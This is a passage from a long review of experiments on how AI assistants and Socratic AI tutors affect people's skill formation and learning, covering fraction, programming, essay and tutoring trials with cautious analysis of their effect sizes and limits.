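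Liu and colleagues fixed this in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first took a pretest of three easy problems without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. This time the control group had a sidebar showing worked solutions to the pretest, and lost it at the same point as the AI group lost the assistant.

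The gap shrank to 6 percentage points (71% against 77%), or 0.20 standard deviations. It was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was not. The loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 12 percentage points. The assistant therefore probably replaced some of what people would have gained from practice, but the loss could be too small to matter.

A third experiment used reading questions like those in the SAT, an American college admissions test. One group answered five questions with GPT-5 and then three new ones without it. They got 76% of the new questions right, compared with 89% in the control group, and skipped 8% of them, compared with 1%. Any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip.

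With no money at stake, people who lose an assistant may stop trying and skip problems. Liu and colleagues treat this loss of persistence as a harm in its own right. But in each experiment, about half of the performance gap would remain even if the AI group had solved all the extra problems it skipped.

Another weakness of the fraction tests is that one of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice. People in the control group had worked on it themselves, so some of their advantage could come from memory rather than skill.

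### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) paid 52 software developers to do two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes and could use instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write all the code correctly. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

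The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%. The paper reports the gap as 17 percentage points, but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15%. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations, which is large, though with 26 people in each group its true size is uncertain. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

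The gap was largest on the debugging questions. During the tasks, the typical developer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical developer with AI ran into one. Some of these errors, such as a warning that appears when a program doesn't wait for a function to finish, taught people about Trio. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI became better at debugging because they had to fix more errors themselves. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't control how many errors people met or plan the comparison between question types in advance.

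Of the tests in these experiments, the debugging questions also come closest to measuring error correction. A fraction test shows whether people can solve a problem, but not whether they would notice a mistake in their own or someone else's solution.

This study also shows how hard it is to keep a control group from using AI. In two early pilot studies, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. An online experiment that only asks people not to use AI could easily underestimate the difference between the groups.

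### A study in which AI improved learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, in the United States, up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and supervisors watched to make sure the others didn't. Everyone then took a short test without AI. About a week later, 204 of the students came back for a test with new questions and another essay, again without AI.

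Students in the control group got 56% of the first test right, and students who had been allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later the control group scored 50%, and the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences were statistically significant. The AI group's second essays also scored higher for style and relevance, but their overall quality was not significantly better.

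Cheating may explain part of the first result. Students in the AI group were about 13 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the immediate gain.

AI may have helped here because it took over work that the tests didn't measure. Students with AI spent about as long on the task as the others, but less of that time on writing and more on reading and searching. The tests then covered facts and concepts. In the fraction experiments, however, the assistant could do the same steps that people later had to do alone.

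The students also had more reason to learn, because they knew that tests would follow and each right answer earned them a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes. The AEA RCT Registry's *Conditions of AI Engagement in Learning* describes a trial on how the incentives people expect and the time they have affect their use of AI while studying. The trial is due to run until August 2027.

The result is surprising given older research on memory. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe considerable evidence that people remember less if they can store information elsewhere, such as on a computer, while they are learning it. But the students mostly used AI to explain the material, which is different from storing it there. In ChatGPT's records, 57% of the students who were allowed AI asked it to explain concepts, while 31% had it draft text.

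Contractor and Reyes compared their result with 22 estimates from 13 other randomised experiments. On average, AI improved learning by 0.18 standard deviations, but some studies found losses, often where AI could do the practice for the learner, as in a trial in school mathematics. Many of the studies that found gains used AI set up as a coach, so the average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots. The Middlebury students used ordinary chatbots, but they attended a selective college, and those with the lowest grades or admission test scores gained little.

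The study is good evidence that an ordinary assistant can help people learn about a subject. It doesn't show that they get better at correcting errors, because nobody asked the students to find the flaw in an argument about carbon capture.

### People who ask for answers

How people use an assistant seems to matter a great deal. At the end of the second fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked people in the AI group what they had mainly used the assistant for. The pretest scores in this table are calculated from the final scores and average changes that the paper reports.

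| Use of the AI | People | Pretest | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 76% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 71% | 76% |
| Not at all | 37 | 78% | 89% |
| No-AI control | 277 | 76% | 77% |

These results don't establish that asking for answers lowered people's scores by 12 points, or that asking for hints did no harm. People who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though both groups had practised without AI. Ignoring the assistant wouldn't have improved their fraction skills, so they were probably more skilled or more determined to begin with, which a pretest of three easy problems couldn't detect. People who asked for hints may have differed from people who asked for answers in the same way.

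Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the developers who had AI and sorted 24 of them into six patterns of use.

| What the developers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
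| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Got the code first, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who left the debugging to the AI scored lowest on the quiz, as we would expect if handing over error correction stops people from learning it. But struggling developers would also have asked the AI for more debugging, and they would probably have done badly anyway. The 86% average comes from two people, and every pattern includes so few that one strong programmer could change its average a lot.

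In the essay study, students who had AI do the writing produced better first essays than the control group, by 0.54 standard deviations, but this advantage disappeared a week later when they wrote without AI. Students who used AI mainly to help them understand kept more of their gain on the knowledge test. But the students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Adjusting for other differences between people helps only if researchers have measured the differences that matter. In a third fraction experiment, Maier and colleagues found that people who asked for complete answers on 10 percentage points more of the practice problems had 32% lower odds of solving each test problem. This estimate adjusts for people's confidence in doing the task without AI, but not for how good they already were at fractions.

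To test whether answer offloading causes the lower scores, researchers have to change how often people offload while keeping the rest of the practice the same. Randomly assigning people to a design that discourages offloading comes closer to this than comparing people who chose to use the assistant differently.

### Showing people how they use the assistant

Maier and colleagues tested two such designs with 704 adults in the UK, who did ten practice problems and then six new ones without AI. Some people practised without AI, some had only the assistant, and others had the assistant plus metacognitive feedback, a points scheme, or both. The assistant gave only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for more, and people with access to it knew they would later take a test alone.

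A language model wrote the feedback from each person's conversation with the assistant, and people saw it after the right answer. Its three parts covered how they had used the assistant, what this meant for their practice, and what to watch for next. For example, someone who had asked for the full answer to a division problem might read that the assistant had chosen the method and done the calculation, so they had practised neither. The last part might suggest that they notice whether they know how to start the next problem. A chart also showed who had done most of the work, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant". The feedback didn't tell people how much help to ask for.

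The points scheme rewarded people for doing more of the work themselves. A right answer earned 10 points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. People outside the scheme got 10 points for every right answer. The points weren't worth any money.

| Group | Right during practice | Complete answers requested | Right on the test alone |
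|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 68% | – | 65% |
| AI only | 77% | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 79% | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 74% | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 78% | 10% | 64% |

The researchers measured the effect of feedback by comparing the two groups that got it with the two AI groups that didn't. Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47). It also raised the odds of solving a test problem by 51%, making the average score about five points higher.

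The evidence for higher test scores is weak. The plausible range for the odds ratio is 0.98 to 2.33, which includes 1, the value for no effect. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to use a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm. An ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

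Feedback also hasn't been shown to strengthen people's skills more than practising alone. People who got feedback scored 67% on the test, and those without AI scored 65%. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −5 to +9 percentage points.

The group that had only the assistant scored three points below the control group, which was not a significant difference. The plausible range for the difference is about −11 to +5 points, which includes the six-point loss in the corrected experiment by Liu and colleagues, so the two studies may not disagree.

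This assistant may also do less harm because people had to ask explicitly for a complete answer. Fewer than 40% of those who had only the assistant ever did so. In the earlier experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. A small change in what an assistant does by default might prevent much of the harm, but none of these experiments compared the two defaults directly.

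With feedback, 38% of people asked for a complete answer at some point, about as many as with the assistant alone. But feedback made people who had asked for one complete answer less likely to ask for another on the next problem. They did so 56% of the time, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

It's still unclear whether their scores rose because they offloaded less. Feedback cut offloading by about five percentage points. Even if the link between offloading and test scores were entirely causal, that would raise the odds of solving a test problem by roughly 20%, much less than the estimated 51%. Either the feedback also helped in some other way, such as by getting people to check whether they understood the method, or the 51% is too high.

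Maier and colleagues also measured whether people could tell when they were wrong. Participants predicted their test scores and rated their confidence in each answer. Feedback may have improved how people practised, but it didn't significantly improve their predictions or increase their confidence in right answers relative to wrong ones.

The points scheme didn't significantly reduce answer offloading. People who had it without feedback got the lowest test scores, although the scheme's effect on scores could be due to chance. The scheme did make people use the assistant less. They could ask for unlimited guidance without losing points, but many seem to have avoided the assistant altogether. When they used it, they still asked for the complete answer on 63% of problems, compared with 51% for people who got feedback.

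In this experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking (those high in "need for cognition") offloaded fewer answers and scored better, but feedback didn't help them significantly more than it helped others. With forcing functions, there was some concern that the benefits went mainly to such people.

### Revealing only part of the answer

An assistant could also protect people's skills by revealing less of the answer. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, using logic puzzles in which people used clues to put six objects in order. The 132 participants worked alone for about 8 minutes, practised for 20 minutes with or without AI, and then worked alone again.

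During practice, people with AI could ask it for help once per puzzle. The AI revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object in one version and of three objects in the other. It was always right. People who asked for help and then solved the puzzle lost a fifth of a point.

The researchers measured how many objects people placed correctly per minute. People who saw three positions seemed to benefit during practice (p < 0.10) and did about as well as the control group once the AI was gone. People who saw one position didn't benefit during practice and did worse than the control group afterwards, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). If anything, people learned less when the assistant showed them fewer positions.

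Revealing one position may have interrupted people's thinking without getting them much closer to a solution. Sometimes it only repeated information already in the clues. It also didn't teach them how to solve the puzzle, just as telling the café owner that her answer begins with a 2 wouldn't teach her about tax. A useful hint would explain the method or point to the faulty step. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about good hints, but it shows that holding back part of the answer isn't enough to make an assistant a better teacher.

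Averages can also hide harm to some users. The next table groups people by how well they did before practice and shows how many objects they placed correctly per minute at the end.

| Practice | Better half at the start | Weaker half at the start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.82 | 3.36 | 1.46 |
| AI reveals three positions | 5.19 | 2.63 | 2.56 |

Three-position help seems to have widened the gap. The weaker half asked for it on 37% of the puzzles, compared with 22% for the better half, and they asked sooner. They were also more likely to say they had found a strategy. But each half had only about 20 people, and the researchers tested each gap separately without testing whether one was bigger than the other.

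Wu and colleagues also compared heavy users of the AI with non-users who had started at a similar level. On the final puzzles, heavy users took an average of 116 seconds and placed 4.2 of six objects correctly, while non-users took 78 seconds and placed 5.0 correctly. Matching people by their starting scores makes this comparison fairer than the raw ones, but it can't rule out that some people learned more slowly during practice and therefore asked for more help.

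### Explanations that people have to use

The psychology experiments on guessing gave some reason to hope that people would learn more if they answered before seeing the AI's answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested this with decisions about nutrition. In one experiment, participants made a choice and then saw a simulated AI's recommendation with an explanation. Their decisions improved, but they didn't learn anything measurable.

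In another experiment, Gajos and Mamykina showed people the AI's explanation without its recommendation, so participants had to decide for themselves. This time participants made better decisions and learned. The researchers think participants processed the explanation more deeply because they needed it to decide.

This suggests making people do some work isn't enough. People who answer first can still treat the explanation as optional once they see the recommendation. If people are told that a dish is high in carbohydrates because of the rice, but not what to choose, they have to use that fact to decide, and they can use it again with the next meal.

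Leaving out the recommendation isn't always safe, though. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, people who saw evidence for the AI's answer without the answer rejected many more correct predictions. The evidence probably has to be clear enough for people to work out which answer it supports.

Contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably give, also taught people more than ordinary explanations did. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* tested them with 628 people who chose exercises for fictional characters, such as Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who isn't very active, wants to build muscle and flexibility, and likes indoor group activities.

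An ordinary explanation for recommending pilates listed everything in its favour: the intensity, the benefits and the group setting. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may be better for building muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. The prediction of what people would choose came from a separate model trained on earlier participants' choices.

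People seemed to learn less when the AI contrasted its choice with a random exercise instead of one they were likely to choose, but the evidence for this was weak. Still, it fits the idea that an explanation teaches more when it addresses a mistake people actually make.

In another version, people chose an exercise first, and the AI then contrasted its recommendation with their choice. Here too, answering first had no clear benefit for learning. People who did so didn't learn significantly more or less than those who saw a predicted choice, but they felt less competent and less in control.

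Contrastive explanations are closer to error correction than most of these designs, because they describe a likely mistake and what is wrong with it. An example for the café owner would be that many people take 20% off the total, but the 20% is a percentage of the price before tax. She could use this on any receipt. But people may learn almost nothing from ordinary explanations, so doing better than those is a low standard.

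### Tests given minutes later

Most of these experiments tested people within minutes of finishing practice, which could exaggerate the harm from AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. This feeling might wear off by the next day, or it might build up in someone who uses AI every day, and a 15-minute session is too short to show which.

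An early test could also miss harm, as it would have in the 1968 joystick experiment, where the harm from physical guidance appeared only later. Bjork's theory predicts the same delay for people who copy answers. The small benefit from metacognitive feedback could grow or disappear over time.

A delayed test is possible even in a fairly small study. Contractor and Reyes paid students $5 for attending only the first session and $50 for attending both, and almost 97% came back.

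Metacognitive feedback might teach people to ask for hints instead of answers, and to keep doing so after the feedback stops. A delayed test without AI would still miss this benefit. To detect it, researchers would have to give people the assistant again without the feedback and see what they ask for.

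## Tutors that ask questions instead of giving answers

Socratic tutoring takes longer than explaining a mistake, because the tutor needs each reply before it can choose the next question. Designers therefore need to know whether people learn enough from the extra work to justify it. Researchers asked this about human tutors and computer programs long before chatbots existed.

### Dialogue compared with text

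Early computer tutors differed in how closely they followed a student's work. An answer-based tutor responds only to the final answer, a step-based tutor responds to each line of working, and a substep-based tutor also asks about the reasoning behind a line. Many people assumed that students would always learn more from more frequent interaction.

VanLehn (2012) presented averages from a review that casts doubt on whether more interaction makes a tutor more effective. Compared with no tutoring, answer-based tutors improved learning by 0.31 standard deviations and step-based tutors by 0.76. Substep-based tutors, which interact the most, averaged only 0.40. The average for human tutors, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, was 0.79, hardly more than for step-based tutors. The averages come from different sets of experiments, so they don't show that extra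 questions do harm. VanLehn concluded that step-based, substep-based and human tutors are about equally effective.

*When are tutorial dialogues more effective than reading?* (VanLehn, Graesser and colleagues, 2007) reports seven physics experiments that tested dialogue more directly. Some students discussed their answers with a human tutor or a computer program, while others read written explanations. Every group got the same content, because earlier tutors had sometimes covered more than the text did.

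LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* reports that in the first two experiments, students who learned through dialogue and students who read written explanations both scored about one standard deviation higher than students who had only read a textbook, but dialogue did not reliably beat the written explanations. But in a later experiment, students who had never taken college physics studied material written for students who had. These beginners learned much more from dialogue than from written explanations, perhaps because they couldn't follow the text alone.

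Students who say more to a tutor tend to learn more, but VanLehn and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. Better students may have more to say. To show that a Socratic chatbot is worth the time, researchers have to compare it with a good written explanation.

### One exchange, step by step

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, made this comparison with problems about fences. In one, a dog daycare uses 500 feet of fencing to enclose a rectangular yard, and one of the sides of length *x* has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing. The learner has to write an equation for the dimensions, which is 2*x* + 2*y* − 10 = 500.

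One participant had to submit an equation before the tutor, a chatbot based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, would respond. The participant wrote *x* + 2*y* = 500.

**Diagnosis.** This equation counts three sides instead of four. The participant might have forgotten how to work out a perimeter, or left out a side because of the gate. A separate program graded the equation, and the chatbot's instructions included the right answer and an explanation, but the chatbot still had to find out why the participant had gone wrong.

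The tutor asked a smaller question: what would the perimeter be without a gate? The participant correctly answered 2*x* + 2*y*, which ruled out the first possibility. The tutor then asked how a 10-foot gate changes the amount of fencing.

In the revised attempt, the participant went back to *x* + 2*y* = 500 but this time explained that the side with the gate wasn't needed, which made the mistake clear. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation.

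Just before the participant got it right, the tutor also asked how to write the length of that side "if we only subtract the 10-foot opening", which comes close to giving the answer away. So a learner can reach the right equation without much independent reasoning. This participant could reuse the method of starting with the whole rectangle and subtracting whatever needs no fence. If a learner still didn't have the correct equation after six replies, the tutor stated it and explained why it was right.

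### Questions compared with explanations

Asher and colleagues recruited 400 American adults online who had just failed a similar problem about a fence along a river. Everyone attempted three practice problems, which involved a gate, internal dividers, and fencing at two different prices. People got one of four kinds of feedback after each attempt:

- **Correct answer:** whether they were right, and the correct equation.
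- **Generic explanation:** the same, plus a prepared explanation and a diagram.
- **Personalised explanation:** the same as the generic version, plus two or three sentences from a language model about their own mistake, if they had made one.
- **Socratic tutoring:** a conversation like the one about the gate.

They then took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. One was the type they had failed at the start, in which a side needs no fence. The practice hadn't covered that type. The last was a challenge question that combined several features.

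| | Correct answer | Generic explanation | Personalised explanation | Socratic tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder versions of practice problems | 41% | 48% | 42% | 54% |
| Type failed at the start | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% |
| Challenge question | 46% | 41% | 36% | 42% |
| Practice time | 6.8 min | 6.8 min | 7.3 min | 13.3 min |
| Frustration (1 to 6) | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

Learners in the Socratic group corrected 131 of their 206 errors (64%) during the conversations. On the harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points above the average of the two explanation groups. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move an average learner to about the 59th percentile. It only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048).

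Socratic tutoring made no clear difference on the other two measures. Scores on the type of problem people had failed rose in every group, from 15% to 64% overall. But the study included only people who got that problem wrong the first time, so some would probably have done better on a second try anyway.

Asher and colleagues predicted that the conversations would take longer, feel more demanding and teach people no more than explanations. They were right only about the time. A result that contradicts the researchers' prediction is less likely to come from wishful analysis, but it could still be due to chance. They also expected explanations to work better than showing only the correct answer, but found no reliable evidence of this.

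The size of the Socratic advantage depends on the comparison. In the published averages, the Socratic group scored 13 points higher than people who saw only the correct answer. The plausible range for that difference is very roughly 3 to 23 points, and the researchers didn't test it separately. Compared with the generic-explanation group alone, the lead was only 6 points, which could easily be chance. Much of the reported 9-point advantage therefore comes from the low scores of people who got personalised explanations.

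The group that saw only the correct answer is close to a no-AI control, since an ordinary answer key could have given the same feedback. But this group practised for about half as long as the Socratic group, and at its pace could have done nearly six problems in the time the Socratic group spent on three. A study would need to give both groups equal practice time to show whether the questions taught people more than extra practice would have.

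The questions themselves may not explain the Socratic group's results. Only that group got another try at a problem after a mistake, and its tutor was encouraging and responded to what each person wrote. Asher and colleagues point out that an ordinary program could make people retry until they were right, or respond to common mistakes with prewritten questions. The AI conversations cost about 12 cents per person.

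People who corrected more of their errors with the tutor did better on the test, even after the researchers controlled for how many problems each person solved on the first attempt. This fits the theory that people learn by turning a failure into a success, but it also fits the simpler explanation that quicker learners both respond better to hints and do better on tests.

In all four groups, people found out about a mistake from the feedback, so nobody had to practise suspecting one.

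### Using an ordinary assistant afterwards

A Socratic tutor might change what people ask for when they go back to an ordinary assistant, even if it doesn't raise test scores much. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in a graduate mobile robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university.

Students used one of two randomly assigned tutors for three programming sessions over six weeks. The Socratic tutor answered requests with questions. The other tutor wouldn't help with a request that was vague or only asked for a solution until the student improved it. It suggested two better versions, which the student could copy. Afterwards, during a three-week project, students could use a version of the chatbot with neither restriction.

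Students using the two tutors made similar kinds of requests in the third session and differed only in the project. Among those who used the unrestricted chatbot for the project, 13 of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor mainly asked for explanations and concepts, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the other tutor. Students who had used the other tutor were more likely to send vague requests to fix errors (8 students, compared with 2 from the Socratic group). About half of each group mostly asked for code.

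This is some of the best evidence that a tutor's effect on how people use AI can last after they stop using the tutor. Project teams with more students who asked for understanding also did better in an oral exam than teams with more students who asked for fixes. But students chose whether to use the chatbot during the project, and those who did may not have been typical of their original groups. Also, no group had used an ordinary chatbot throughout, so the gap could partly reflect a bad habit that the other tutor encouraged. In the third session, students had copied 17 of that tutor's 35 suggested requests unchanged.

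The evidence on learning is weaker. Students with the Socratic tutor did worse on the tasks in the first session, then caught up. In the third session, their scores rose 0.72 standard deviations more from pre-test to post-test than the comparison group's. However, they had started that session 0.52 standard deviations behind, so much of the larger gain was catching up, and they finished only about 0.20 ahead. A group that scores unusually low on one test also tends to score closer to the average on the next anyway.

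### When questions don't help

In another experiment, an unrestricted chatbot beat a Socratic one. In *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*, Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes taught nuclear safety procedures to 50 people who knew nothing about them. Participants watched a video, took a test, worked through questions with one of three systems, and immediately took another test. One system was the unrestricted chatbot, one gave hints but no final answers, and one adjusted the difficulty using signals from a headband that measured brain activity.

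People with the ordinary chatbot learned significantly more than people with either of the other systems, by a large margin (more than 0.8 standard deviations). Most of them just asked for answers. People with the Socratic chatbot tried to reason through its hints at first, but gradually disengaged. The adaptive system produced the strongest signs of engagement in the brain recordings but not the most learning, so measuring engagement can't replace testing what people learned.

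Clin Deffarges and colleagues suspect that the ordinary chatbot did better only because the final test came straight after practice. Research on memory makes this plausible, but they didn't give a later test. The subject may also have mattered. A learner can work out the fence equation from the information in the problem but can't reason their way to a safety rule they don't know. The test mostly covered facts, which direct answers may teach better.

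In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi compared Socratic and ordinary chatbots among 122 students aged 14 to 18 at two schools. Students interacted more with the Socratic chatbot, but they didn't learn significantly more, and a larger share found it less helpful. Without the AI, students generally struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations. The older physics experiments had also suggested that more conversation doesn't necessarily lead to more learning.

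### A tutor one click away

Khanmigo is a tutor on Khan Academy, an online platform with lessons and exercises. Like commercial study modes and the hint-giving tutor in a Turkish school trial, it gives guidance instead of answers. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. They randomly chose grades within each school to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial maths sessions. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which often included other practice software.

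Students in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student to about the 53rd percentile. For students who stayed in the remedial programme throughout the second year, the implied gain was 0.14 standard deviations. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, focuses on this larger figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. Khan Academy had no part in designing or running the study.

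Neither figure isolates the AI tutor's effect, because students in the chosen grades also got Khan Academy exercises matched to their level. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo found a gain of about 0.005 per hour on average, and 0.009 in classrooms where students mastered skills most efficiently. The exercises alone could therefore account for the whole improvement.

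Students hardly used the tutor. In the second year, 96% of the students whose records the researchers could match sent Khanmigo at least one message. But the typical student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Messages fell into five groups:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions, without reasoning | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested requests for help | 24.2% |
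| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal replies such as "idk", or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Unrelated messages, such as asking for an essay about pizza | 9.3% |

The short answers may be appropriate, since a question like "What is 6 times 8?" only calls for a number. But few students explained their thinking, and a Socratic tutor needs those explanations to diagnose mistakes. In the fence problem, the participant's mistake became clear only when they explained their reasoning.

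Low use also affects tools other than Khanmigo. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial in which some students had support from a human tutor alongside a learning platform and others worked independently. Both groups barely used the platform, and the tutor didn't make students more likely to log on.

### Stepping in after a mistake

Asher and colleagues think that many AI tutors fail because they wait for students to ask. Students may not know what to ask, may not want to, or may ask before they have tried the problem. Their own tutor waited for an attempt and then started a conversation whether or not the learner wanted one.

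*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) tested the same approach with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Students who got the first question in a maths unit wrong received either a prepared hint or a chat with a tutor. In each chat, a human tutor either wrote the messages or approved, edited or replaced drafts from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Students then tried the same question again, got more chances on similar ones if they were still wrong, and moved on to a new topic.

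| | Prepared hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the second attempt at the same question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Right on at least one question after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Right on the first question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's students did 10 points better than those who got hints. They also did 5.5 points better than students with human tutors, but the plausible range is −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM and the human tutors may be equally good.

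Supervisors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's messages unchanged. They later reviewed the 926 messages they had edited or rewritten and found only five factual errors. The trial nevertheless tested the model working with a supervisor. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform also presented the tutor to students as human, and students may make more effort for a person than for a program.

In a much larger experiment, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tutor that worked without a human supervisor. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes the maths platform they built and tried with more than 6,000 middle-school students in the Tennessee district where Oreopoulos and Low had studied Khanmigo. Students without the AI tutor saw a worked solution when they made a mistake. The tutor instead guided students through the solution step by step after their first mistake, and gave them a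 hint about how to begin if they asked. Separately, the researchers required half the students to get three questions in a row right before moving on.

Among students with this requirement, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to answer correctly straight after a mistake, but took almost three minutes longer to reach their next right answer. A week later, working without AI, they got 40.2% of the questions on the first exercise right, compared with 37.0% for students who had practised without AI (p = 0.065). If this 3-point gain is real, it is about as large as the benefit of practising that exercise at all. On the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, the two groups did essentially equally well.

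For students who could move on freely, the AI made almost no difference a week later, even though it still stepped in after mistakes. Without the AI, requiring three right answers in a row raised the share of students who achieved this by 29 percentage points but didn't improve their later scores, so a short run of right answers is poor evidence of lasting skill. Perhaps students benefit from a tutor's guidance only if they then have to succeed on their own, but the data are too imprecise to show whether the AI helped more with the requirement than without it.

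*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports better results at Harvard, where physics students took one lesson in class and another with an AI tutor designed for the course, in random order. They learned significantly more in less time with the tutor, and Oreopoulos and Low describe the gain as roughly double. Students could hardly ignore this tutor, because it delivered the lesson. But the trial compared the tutor with a class, not with the same material in another form, and tested students immediately afterwards. It shows that a well-designed AI lesson can teach well, but not whether asking questions was the reason.

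These results fit the idea that a tutor should step in without being asked, but none of the experiments compared a tutor that steps in with the same tutor waiting to be asked. The trials also differ in too many other ways to show whether stepping in is better. Khanmigo and the robotics tutors both waited for students to ask, for example, but remedial pupils in Tennessee had little reason to consult Khanmigo, while the robotics students had a task to finish and sent their tutors an average of nine messages in the third session.

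In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically when an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it, either in general or after mistakes. This was only a partial test, because students still had to start the conversation and the window didn't respond to particular errors. Khan Academy has since redesigned Khanmigo to be more active during practice, but the redesign came too late to be included in the trial.

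The software must also detect a mistake before it can step in. The tutors in these experiments had access to the answer key and every attempt. The café owner's assistant has no answer key giving £200, so it can step in only if she shows it her working and it calculates the right answer itself.

### Frustration among weaker learners

A common objection to Socratic tutors is that they are hardest on the people who most need help. Someone who couldn't answer the original question may not be able to answer the smaller ones either, and more questions only give them more chances to fail. One Khanmigo user wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "just give me it I already got it wrong".

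When teachers supervising LearnLM changed its messages, their most common reason, in 44% of cases, was to adjust the pace so that students didn't become exasperated. One teacher said students sometimes got so frustrated that they lost all interest in the question. Another said LearnLM asked students to explain an answer they had already got right, when they just wanted to leave.

Asher and colleagues had the same concern, but people in their Socratic group were less frustrated than those who got explanations, and found the practice less draining and effortful. The reduction in drain and effort was larger for people who started with lower scores. In the physics experiments, too, dialogue helped most when students were studying material too advanced for them.

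The studies may disagree partly because they compared Socratic tutoring with different alternatives. Asher and colleagues compared it with feedback that told people they were wrong and then moved on, so only the tutor gave them a chance to recover. Blasco and Charisi compared it with a chatbot that gave direct answers more readily, so the tutor's questions could feel like an obstacle. The adults in the fence experiment were also paid for a single short session, while pupils may use the same tutor every week.

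Smaller questions probably help only if learners know enough to answer them. Asher and colleagues expect that learners who don't will need ordinary teaching first. Nobody in their experiment could solve the first problem, but the experiment didn't vary how far behind participants were, so it couldn't show when questions stop helping.

Two limits on the questioning may have kept frustration down. The tutor gave the answer after six unsuccessful replies, so nobody stayed stuck for long. And once a learner got the equation right, its instructions were to congratulate them, briefly explain why it was correct, and ask nothing more.

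## Trials lasting weeks or months

The way people use an assistant can change over time, which a 15-minute experiment would miss. For example, someone who asks for hints in the first week may be asking for answers by the tenth. Several trials have followed people for weeks or months, or tested them some time after they practised. The trials differ in whether people could get help at any time or only after a delay, whether they requested it or the software offered it automatically, and whether it included the answer.

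### One model, two sets of instructions

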